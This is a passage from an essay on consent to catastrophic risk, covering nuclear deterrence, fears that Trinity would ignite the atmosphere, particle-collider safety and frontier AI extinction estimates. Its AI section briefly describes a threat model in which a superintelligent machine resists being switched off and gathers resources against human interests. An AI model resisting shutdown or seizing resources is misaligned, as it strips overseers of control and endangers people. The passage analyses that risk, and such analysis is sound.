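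A smaller war in the same simulations is more relevant to consent. India and Pakistan use 250 weapons and kill 97 million people, and another 1.4 billion starve. The two countries lose less than a tenth of their calories from crops and fish because they lie closer to the equator, while the nuclear-armed countries further north, including Britain and France, lose between 30 and 86 percent. People in Britain could therefore go hungry because of a war between two governments they had no part in choosing.

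These numbers depend on how much soot the fires would make and how high it would rise, and scientists disagree about both. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled a war with 100 small weapons and found that little of the soot would rise high enough to cool the planet. Critics replied that the team had assumed too little fuel in the burning city. The numbers also depend on how food is shared. If people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing and divided food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even after a war with 500 weapons, though it is hard to imagine governments managing this.

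Nuclear war is a common-cause risk (a single event harms everyone exposed), but it would probably not cause extinction. Even in the worst simulation, about a billion people survive, and Australia could still grow a good deal of wheat. In the 1980s some writers thought a full-scale war might end the species. Sterre van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), doubts this but expects such a war to kill enough people to destroy the states that fought it.

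### October 1962

The world came close to such a war when the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba and the United States blockaded the island. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war between one in three and one in two, though Nye points out that this did not necessarily mean an unlimited nuclear war. On 27 October, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain ordered his men to ready the torpedo before other officers calmed him down. The crisis ended in a compromise, and the United States quietly removed its missiles from Turkey.

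Suppose the chance of a bomb falling on a given American city was only a tenth of Kennedy's lower figure. The people there would still have faced a risk of about 3 percent over two weeks, more than three times an American's lifetime risk of dying on the road at today's rates.

Some opponents of deterrence argue that such risks add up until war is nearly certain. A 1 percent chance every year comes to 63 percent over a century, if each year is independent of the others. Nye replies that the years aren't independent, since war was less likely in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the leaders on both sides. This is a fair objection to the arithmetic. Nuclear powers can learn from crises, as New York learned from its electrical accidents, but they have to learn from near misses rather than actual deaths. A crisis can also make a later war more likely, if it leaves the next set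 of leaders angrier or more confident.

### Guardians and monarchs

One defence of leaving such decisions to a few officials is that the subject is too technical for voters. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that nuclear policy is the best case for "guardianship", or rule by a small group with superior knowledge and virtue, and that the case fails even there. People who know how a missile works don't thereby know when surrender would be better than fighting on. The experts also made ordinary mistakes. As late as 1982, the warning centre of North America's air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply.

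Dahl asks readers to compare two strategies. The first has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if it fails, almost every American dies. The second is more likely to fail, but the war would kill only about a quarter of the population. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of war is 5 percent under the first strategy and 20 percent under the second. The expected number of deaths is then about the same, since 5 percent of everyone equals 20 percent of a quarter. The choice depends on how much worse it is to lose a whole country than a quarter of one, and generals know no more about that than other citizens do.

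Dahl did not think American officials were full guardians, because they still answer, to some extent, to politicians whom voters can dismiss. Under guardianship, people give up authority permanently. Elaine Scarry, in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), thinks nuclear weapons make even this limited control impossible. The American constitution requires Congress and the citizens to test the case for war, and a conventional war needs many people willing to fight it, whereas a nuclear launch needs very few. Scarry told Rachel Ablow in *An Interview with Elaine Scarry* (2019) that the design of the weapons "requires that the population be eliminated from the decision about going to war."

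Van Buuren thinks part of this is a choice. When enemy missiles are already on their way, a president has only minutes to decide. But in 1985 the United States estimated that after a Soviet attack on Europe it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first, which is long enough for a legislature to meet. States could also choose to retaliate slowly. Parliaments regularly approve funding for these arsenals, which is collective consent to owning them, though not to any particular use.

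More democracy at home wouldn't give the family in Leeds a vote in Pakistan. Van Buuren writes that even if all nine nuclear-armed states were perfectly democratic, "only their voters would decide" how many weapons exist and what counts as a reason to use them. The problem also affects allies that rely on another country's arsenal. In the 1980s, the nuclear weapons in the Netherlands were secretly replaced despite the largest protests in the country's history.

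### Civilians as hostages

The philosopher Steven Lee described nuclear deterrence as holding civilians hostage, and van Buuren adopts the description. None of the earlier precedents faces this moral charge. A threat to destroy Moscow restrains the Kremlin because people live there, whereas drivers gain nothing from endangering pedestrians.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whose *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) makes a similar complaint, compared two imaginary defences. One would send half of all incoming missiles back to their launch sites. The other would deflect them onto enemy cities chosen by the defender. The two might kill the same number of civilians, since the launch sites could be near the enemy's cities. Dworkin would allow only the first, because the second uses the danger to civilians as a means of preventing the attack.

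Scott Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), wants the United States to answer the charge by targeting an enemy's military power and senior leaders instead of its population. This would be an improvement, but perhaps not a large one. Dahl mentions a 1962 West German war game in which players attacked only military targets and still killed a simulated 10 to 15 million people. Better targeting also wouldn't do much for people in countries outside the conflict if soot from the fires ruined their harvests. Brazilians, for example, are bystanders, much like Jeb the farmer under the flight path, because nobody threatens them in order to restrain Russia.

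### The lesser evil

Defenders of deterrence mostly accept that nobody asked the people at risk for their consent, but they argue that giving up the weapons would be worse. Nye thinks that a state that disarmed alone could embolden aggressors and end up "both red and dead", conquered as well as bombed. Nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to make a bomb, and getting nine rival governments to disarm together is extremely hard. He also credits deterrence with contributing to the longest period without a war between great powers in four centuries, though the size of that contribution is difficult to know because nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without the weapons.

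In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Gregory Kavka set out three conditions for justifying a threat of nuclear retaliation. The state must face an extremely harmful and unjust attack that it probably can't prevent without sincerely intending to retaliate. That intention must be very likely to prevent the attack, and a sober weighing of the possible harms and their probabilities must clearly favour having it. Kavka accepted that the retaliation itself could be plainly wrong, since it would kill millions of innocent people and save nobody. He concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

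Dworkin had objected that anyone who makes a nuclear threat must be able to show the people it endangers that they benefit from it overall. Kavka called this requirement too strict because it would also forbid quarantines, and would forbid private cars unless non-drivers gained from them. He was already defending a risk to whole countries by objecting that the consent test proves too much.

Neither example helps Kavka much. Non-drivers who are worse off because of motoring have a complaint, and people in quarantine are the source of the danger, unlike a child in Moscow or São Paulo. Kavka would let benefits to some people justify a practice if they sufficiently outweigh the losses to others, which is the same risky exemption needed to permit coal use in 1900.

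The lesser-evil argument is better when it applies to each person separately, but then whether it succeeds depends on the person. Suppose keeping the weapons carries a chance *p* of a nuclear war that would kill her, while giving them up carries a chance *r* of such a war and a chance *q* of foreign domination. If death counts as a loss of 1 and domination as a loss of *d*, deterrence is better for her when *p* < *r* + *qd*. An American in 1980 might have put *p* at 2 percent, *r* at zero and *q* at 20 percent. By those estimates, deterrence was in her interest if living under Soviet rule was more than a tenth as bad as dying.

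In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), the philosopher Anthony Kenny asked whether anyone could believe that Poles under martial law wanted the West to end their misery by dropping a nuclear bomb on Warsaw. Surely they didn't, which suggests that *d* is well below 1 but does not show that it is below a tenth. Deterrence means accepting a small chance of being bombed in exchange for a lower chance of domination, and a reasonable person might accept that.

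For a Brazilian whom neither superpower planned to occupy, *q* was close to zero, so deterrence was in her interest only if disarmament would have made nuclear war more likely (*p* < *r*). This is possible, since the only country ever attacked with nuclear weapons had none to retaliate with. But it is much harder to establish than the claim that Soviet rule would have been bad for Americans. Jeff McMahan (1986) makes the related argument that a comparison between nuclear war and Soviet domination must count people everywhere and in future generations.

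### The dynamite and the race

Kavka imagines a person in a room with dynamite that is about to explode. The person can avoid serious injury only by throwing it out of the window, where it might hurt passers-by. He thinks throwing it is permissible, although a heroic person might not do it. If he is right, necessity can exempt someone from needing the consent of the people they put at risk. This exemption has two obvious conditions: the threat must already exist, and there must be no safer way to deal with it. It therefore doesn't cover a person who lit the fuse or could have put it out.

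This exemption is attractive to anyone in a race. A government or company can argue that a rival is about to build something dangerous, so it should build it before the rival does. The scientists who began the American bomb project reasoned this way about Nazi Germany, and with the evidence they had in 1942 it was a serious argument. But people who begin a project out of necessity may not stop when the necessity ends. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed, and the first test, Trinity, took place two months after Germany surrendered.

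A race can also create the threat that is supposed to justify it. Dahl describes how the United States began fitting several warheads, each with its own target, to a single missile. Critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did. By the 1980s the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to one warhead per missile. Each side could truthfully point to the other's missiles, but neither was responding to a danger it had no part in creating.

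Nuclear weapons are supposed to stop a rival from using its own. But if the main danger of advanced AI is that it escapes its makers' control, as many people fear, building a second system does nothing to stop the first from going wrong. Suppose a careless company's project carries a 10 percent chance of disaster and a careful company's carries 5 percent. If the careful company's entry makes the careless one give up, the risk falls from 10 percent to 5 percent. But if both go ahead and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5 percent. The careful company therefore has to show that it will displace its rival or make it safer, not merely that its own project is less risky.

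It must also show that there was no safer option, such as an agreement that neither side will build the technology. This may be easier to agree before anyone has built it, since nobody has to give up a weapon they already rely on, but it may be harder to check that everyone complies. Either way, a company that has never seriously sought an agreement can't say that none was available.

### What other countries agreed to

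Countries without nuclear weapons have had some chance to give or refuse collective consent. They came closest to giving it in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which is a model for some proposals for international approval of AI. The treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states. Its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nye puts its membership at 191, so most of the world has arguably accepted the risk from those five arsenals, though only in return for the promise to negotiate disarmament. That acceptance doesn't cover the arsenals of India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, or of North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

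In the mid-1990s, 78 countries supported asking the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was lawful. According to Scarry, the United States repeatedly argued that firing the weapons was a future event and therefore hypothetical. That is a strange reply to a complaint about risk, since all risks concern future events. In 1996 the Court advised that threatening or using the weapons would generally break the laws of war. It could not decide about "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake, so it left open something like the necessity exemption without endorsing it. The judges split seven to seven on this part, and the president's casting vote decided it. They held unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on disarmament and bring them to a conclusion.

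In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which comes closer to an explicit refusal of consent. Nye counts 91 signatories by 2022. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor have most of the allies that rely on American weapons. The Netherlands was the only NATO member at the talks and cast the only vote against. The treaty doesn't bind countries that stay outside it, so those who refuse the risk are still exposed to it.

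Many supporters of deterrence also attach conditions. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops gave it "strictly conditional acceptance" (quoted in Sagan's essay) as a step towards disarmament. Nye's conditions include lowering the near-term risk of war and trying to rely less on nuclear weapons over time.

Nuclear powers are doing badly by that standard. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. This left the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades, as Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein note in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits while the two sides negotiated a new agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). His government wants China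 in any new deal. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has little reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000.

Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Reuters reports in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'* (2026) that they announced no plans for arms-control talks.

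Deterrence is therefore a disputed exception to the need for consent, and a poor precedent for ignoring it. The objection to the consent test depends on cases that nearly everyone agrees were permissible, but 122 governments voted to outlaw this one. Defenders of deterrence may still be right that a state facing a nuclear-armed enemy should not disarm alone. That would justify keeping the weapons while looking in good faith for a safer arrangement, but not rejecting one, and it would do little to justify creating a new danger of the same size.

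## The Trinity test and particle colliders: a tiny chance of ending everything

Before Trinity, the first nuclear weapons test, some of the scientists wondered whether the explosion might kill everybody by starting a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world. Half a century later, people had similar fears about two particle colliders. These experiments are the closest precedents for AI, because the harm people feared was the end of the human race. Nobody asked the human race for permission, yet few people now think that the collider physicists did wrong.

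### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In July 1942 a small group of theorists met at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), they included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. Teller was already thinking about a larger bomb, in which a fission explosion would make light nuclei fuse and release more energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei are fairly light. If a bomb made them fuse, the energy might heat the surrounding air until its nuclei fused too, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

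Bethe dismissed the idea at once, but Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who helped run the bomb project, took it seriously. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

Konopinski and Teller studied the problem during the war. In August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, they and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report. For the fire to spread, each newly heated region of air would have to produce more energy than it lost. The three physicists deliberately overestimated the energy produced by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched and by choosing a high figure for the energy of each reaction.

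Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. Fast-moving nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away, and air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating anything nearby. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at around 100 billion degrees the losses were less than three times the gains.

A bomb would also have to heat a large enough volume of air at once, because energetic particles would escape from a smaller region before they could keep it hot. The physicists put the minimum at a ball of air about 57 metres in radius. Heating it to the dangerous temperature would take the energy from splitting every atom in roughly 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Even with a big enough bomb, the escaping radiation would collide with hot electrons and carry off more of their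 energy, which would stop the fire within a few hundred metres.

The report ends less confidently. It mentions a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and it calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Häggström quotes this as a sign that the people in charge of Trinity went ahead without being sure. The report was written a year after the test, which weakens his point. But in October 1945 Teller had told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risks were greater at the first test than they would be for a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make its risks look small by comparison.

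The conclusion has held up. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way. Igniting an ocean would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and seawater with twenty times its actual concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

### Three chances in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. As Kent (2003) describes it in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Compton would have called off the test if the chance of global catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

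Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, can't see how any calculation could have produced this number, since the report contains no probability and no way of working one out. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Buck may have misunderstood Compton, but Kent points out that Compton never corrected an account that made him look as if he had gambled with humanity. Kent infers that Compton probably did say what Buck reported. If so, a leader of the project thought he could decide how much risk of extinction was acceptable.

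There seems to be no record that the scientists took the question to the president or Congress. James Conant, a senior official on the project, knew about it. When the flash at Trinity lasted longer than he expected, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire, which people had been joking about a few minutes earlier. Fermi had reportedly been taking bets, also as a joke, on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. The project was secret, so the people of New Mexico had no chance to object.

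Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in a different branch of physics, did object to a later test. In 1946, before the United States exploded a bomb underwater, he wrote to Bethe that the explosion might ignite the sea. He admitted knowing little nuclear physics, but he thought any argument for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe would look very weak to an outsider. He also worried that the public would turn against science if people later learned that the evidence for safety had been flimsy.

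### Strange matter and black holes

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Shortly before it started up, newspapers and magazines began asking whether it could destroy the Earth.

The fear that physicists examined most closely involved strange matter. Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down, and strange matter would contain a third. Kent lists five conditions for it to be dangerous. Strange matter would have to be stable, and small negatively charged lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to be able to exist. The collider would have to make one. The strangelet would then have to slow down in ordinary matter without breaking up, and absorb nuclei and grow until it had consumed the planet. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first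 three conditions convincing, but if those three were possible, the last two would be plausible.

People also worried that space might not be in its lowest energy state. If so, a violent enough collision could start a bubble of "true vacuum" that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Concerns about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN started up near Geneva in 2008, were mostly about microscopic black holes that might sink into the Earth and slowly swallow it.

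The main reply to all these fears is that such collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often with more energy than any collider can produce. The Earth has already survived as many of these collisions as about a million LHC experiments would produce, according to a German leaflet from KIT, a university in Karlsruhe.

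The evidence from cosmic rays is better than what the physicists had in 1945, but it has a gap. Anything a cosmic ray creates by hitting something at rest keeps moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth. A head-on collision between two beams can create something almost at rest, which would have more chance to do damage. To close the gap, physicists had to consider collisions between cosmic rays in open space, or stars dense enough to stop even a fast-moving black hole.

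Using our own survival as evidence is also a problem. If collisions like these destroyed most planets, people would still find themselves on one that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005. They corrected for it using estimates of when planets formed, and concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year. That is reassuring, but RHIC had already been running for five years on a safety case that didn't account for this problem.

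### What a small chance of extinction costs

If something has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000, or 8,000. This is the average number of deaths per Earth if the same gamble were taken on many Earths, though on each one either everyone or nobody would die. Each person's chance of dying is below the cutoff Smith applied to the toast example, so a rule that considered only individual risks would allow the gamble.

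Kent applied this arithmetic to the RHIC safety studies. A group that included the CERN physicist Alvaro de Rújula had used the number of exploding stars to show that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, which they called a "safe and stringent upper bound". With six billion people alive at the time, that bound allows for up to 120 expected deaths. Brookhaven's own reviewers based their estimate on the survival of the Moon, and on their most cautious assumptions the risk could be as high as one in 10,000, or 600,000 expected deaths. Their first draft described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

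After Kent criticised them, the reviewers withdrew the remark and refined the worst-case figure to one in 100,000, which allows for 60,000 expected deaths. They said their confidence came from the theory, not from these figures. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific answer but a poor one for the public. He understood that the government had approved the collider partly on the strength of the first draft, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get the government to reconsider.

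These figures are upper limits. The Moon's survival shows that the risk can't exceed a certain amount, but the true risk may well be zero. Kent objects to treating the limit alone as enough, because anyone who does so must be willing to run the experiment even if the risk is as high as the limit allows. He argues that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 bystanders through a radiation leak, and that a gamble with the same expected death toll is at least as bad.

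De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, and the objection has some merit. Häggström, who does the same calculation for AI, warns that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to strange conclusions, and he won't condemn a risk on that basis alone. But regulators have used probabilities as small as one in a million. Kent notes that British radiation rules set that as the yearly limit for certain accidents at nuclear waste sites, which would typically kill fewer than ten people. Adjusting the limit for an accident that would kill everyone gives about one in a million billion per year, and Kent would set it lower still to allow for future generations.

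Kent expected the objection that such a strict standard would halt human activity. He wanted to see examples before abandoning the standard, and thought that more research and some cautious trial runs could have greatly lowered the limit on RHIC's risk. Others proposed accepting any man-made risk smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent disagreed because people don't usually accept that an unavoidable natural danger entitles somebody to add an avoidable one. For example, an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could hardly excuse itself by saying that they would all have died eventually.

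### When the calculation may be wrong

Even a very strict limit helps only if the calculation behind it is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the chance that people actually face is

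P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw alone then adds a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe. That is a thousand times the report's figure, so nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the experts have made a mistake. With eight billion people exposed, the expected deaths rise from 8 to about 8,000.

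Experts make mistakes even when they know that lives depend on their work. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues count about thirty steps in the argument from exploding stars. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far higher than the risk the argument was supposed to rule out.

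This could seem to prove too much, because nobody can show with certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. The three philosophers reply that there is no plausible way a dropped pencil could do this, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. A collider is different because physicists have described specific ways it might be dangerous.

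The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. That chance could be extremely small, since a flawed safety report wouldn't mean that strangelets exist, but Ord and colleagues reply that this claim needs an argument too. Suppose society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below about 0.15 percent.

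Physicists did offer something like this argument for black holes. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several reasons to think the LHC was safe. Theory predicts that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, and the Earth would have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays long ago and survived. If they lose their charge too, they must either grow too slowly to matter or grow so fast that those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All of these reasons would have to fail before anyone was in danger. Kent cautions that separate arguments about physics often share assumptions, so one mistake could weaken several at once. Even so, this case for safety is much stronger than one that rests on a single long calculation.

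Writing about AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues from cases like these that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. So someone who raises the alarm needs only to show that the danger is credible, while someone who dismisses it needs very strong evidence. Price gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a one-in-100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, but the engineers whom Richard Feynman asked afterwards put it at about one in 100.

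### What the courts decided

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued CERN and several American agencies in Hawaii to stop the LHC, arguing that the United States should have prepared an environmental impact statement. The US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case that September (*Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, 2008). American agencies had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and had no vote at CERN, so the law on impact statements didn't apply. The judge remarked that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" but thought it belonged in politics.

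The Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). It held that a speculative fear of future harm doesn't give anyone the right to sue, and that an American ruling would have no effect on CERN. Neither court decided whether the collider was safe.

A German woman living in Zurich wanted Germany, a member of CERN, to press for lower collision energies until somebody had disproved the warnings by experiment. The Federal Constitutional Court turned her down in BVerfG (2010), but it held that the greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. If a scientific project could cause harm on an apocalyptic scale, the best available knowledge must "practically exclude" that outcome. If a credible possibility remains, the state must take precautions and must not take part in the project itself.

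The judges thought the LHC met this standard. Most scientists considered the danger ruled out, and even the minority claimed only that nobody had refuted their theories. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the court found that the woman couldn't give "a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen. The judges held that all citizens have to bear any doubt that remains beyond the limits of present knowledge, since large experiments in basic science would otherwise hardly be possible. In deciding the case, the court relied on the objection that a strict test proves too much.

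### Evidence in place of consent

The German ruling suggests another exemption from the need for consent, for risks that the evidence practically rules out. This exemption makes sense because someone who objects to such a risk has little more to complain about than someone who objects to a dropped pencil. Informed and reasonable people would presumably accept the risk if asked, so hypothetical consent seems to be enough here.

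Collective consent played a smaller part. Twenty European states ran CERN, and their delegates voted on its programme. *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert, 2008) examined the black-hole question for the German parliament before the LHC started. But a black hole would also have destroyed Brazil, whose government had no vote. The LHC was acceptable to people outside Europe because of the evidence that it was safe.

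Evidence of safety can substitute for consent only if the people exposed to the risk, or experts they have reason to trust, can check it. The LHC meets this condition fairly well. CERN's physicists published their arguments, and when the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed them, Giddings and Mangano answered some of his points in public. At Trinity, nobody outside a secret project could check the evidence. The physicists turned out to be right, but people who knew nothing of the danger had no reason to trust them. The case for hurrying was also weaker by then, because Germany was already defeated.

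*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, by the law professor Johnson (2017), describes faults in CERN's reviews also. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC might. CERN then relied on the prediction that black holes evaporate. When a pioneer of that theory questioned the prediction, CERN commissioned the work that led to the 2008 paper. All five members of the group that wrote CERN's final safety report worked in its theory division. John Ellis, one of CERN's leading theorists, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion".

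None of this shows that the LHC was dangerous. Scientists should change their arguments in response to criticism, and half the world's particle physicists used CERN, so outside experts were hard to find. But Johnson suggests that when judges can't follow the physics, they should ask who did the assessment, what those people stood to lose, and how many judgement calls the argument required. Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone built the machine, and to involve experts with no stake in the project.

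CERN's chief scientist told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small. He may have had good reason to worry that the public would misunderstand a tiny number. But people who hear only "zero" can't judge whether the risk is small enough to take without their consent.

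## Frontier AI: how large the risk is said to be and who has been asked

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people at nearly everything. He added that the people building it sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

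Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two of his former colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

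CERN's officials told the public that the chance of disaster was zero, and its physicists had evidence from cosmic rays to support this. An AI company can hardly claim the same exemption from seeking consent while its head of alignment research puts the chance above one in ten.

### A warning, a threat or an advertisement

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people, although Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Some readers suspected marketing. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and investors might assume that a product capable of ending the world must be very powerful. Coxon told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had quit two months before his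 shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. This is a good defence for him, but not for the colleagues who stayed. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, read Hubinger's post literally, as a threat.

The speakers' motives matter less to the consent question than one might expect. Suppose a man points a revolver at a stranger, believes one of its ten chambers is loaded, and pulls the trigger. He has done something wrong even if the revolver was empty. People who believe they are helping to impose a 10 percent chance of extinction are in a similar position, whatever the true risk is, unless they can show that their work lowers a risk others would impose anyway. If they state that risk without believing it, they are frightening the public for money, which is a different wrong.

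### Where the numbers come from

Häggström sets out the case for taking the danger seriously in three steps. First, it is possible to build a machine far better than any human at the things that would help it take over the world. Second, people may manage this fairly soon. Third, unless its makers get its goals right, the machine's goals may be quite different from people's. Whatever its goals are, avoiding being switched off and gathering resources will probably help it achieve them, and people could get in the way of both.

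The third step causes much of the disagreement. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson grants that a superintelligence could care only about something as silly as making paperclips, but he doubts that intelligence and goals are so independent in practice. He thinks education has generally improved people's aims as well as their abilities, and he points out that a future system may have many partial goals instead of one. But his evidence comes from humans, who start with some sympathy for one another. Aaronson accepts that a machine might learn all of moral philosophy without caring about any of it.

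His estimate is correspondingly low. He gave about a 2 percent chance that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has said 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk has said as much as 20 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said 25 percent, but for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that leave many survivors. Hubinger's figure covers only ten years, while others set no date. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave no number in his statement that month. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment, and says that most people could then die. These are estimates of different things, so averaging them would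 not tell us much.

None of them rests on observed frequencies. American officials can count road deaths and work out a driver's risk, but nobody can count the planets on which people built superintelligence and see how many went silent. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, jokes that he reached his 2 percent by taking the geometric mean of what two groups of friends would consider sane, about 50 percent and about 0.1 percent. The sum does work out:

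√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022.

If the second group had said 0.01 percent instead, he would have ended up with 0.7 percent, without anyone learning anything new about AI.

A probability like this measures how strongly someone believes something. It can be more or less reasonable, like a doctor's guess about a patient with an unknown disease, but it is less reliable than a crash statistic. It does show how large a danger the speaker has in mind. A 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years is about 1 percent a year, roughly ninety times an American's yearly chance of dying on the road. Even 0.1 percent, the figure Aaronson attributes to his calmer friends, means eight million expected deaths among eight billion people.

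### If the danger is imaginary

Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that people should respond to Coxon and Hubinger's numbers by challenging the industry's framing of the debate rather than by offering a different number. He says the industry has been allowed to set the terms, drawing on a long history of stories about intelligent machines and on a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He complains that journalists assumed Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they build the technology.

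Ball is right that knowing how to build a system doesn't make someone an authority on whether it could end the world. The generals in Robert Dahl's discussion of nuclear weapons had the same limitation. But the source of a fear doesn't determine whether it is justified, and the fear of AI did not start with people who had a financial stake in it. Ball mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings. Hinton had already left Google when he told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

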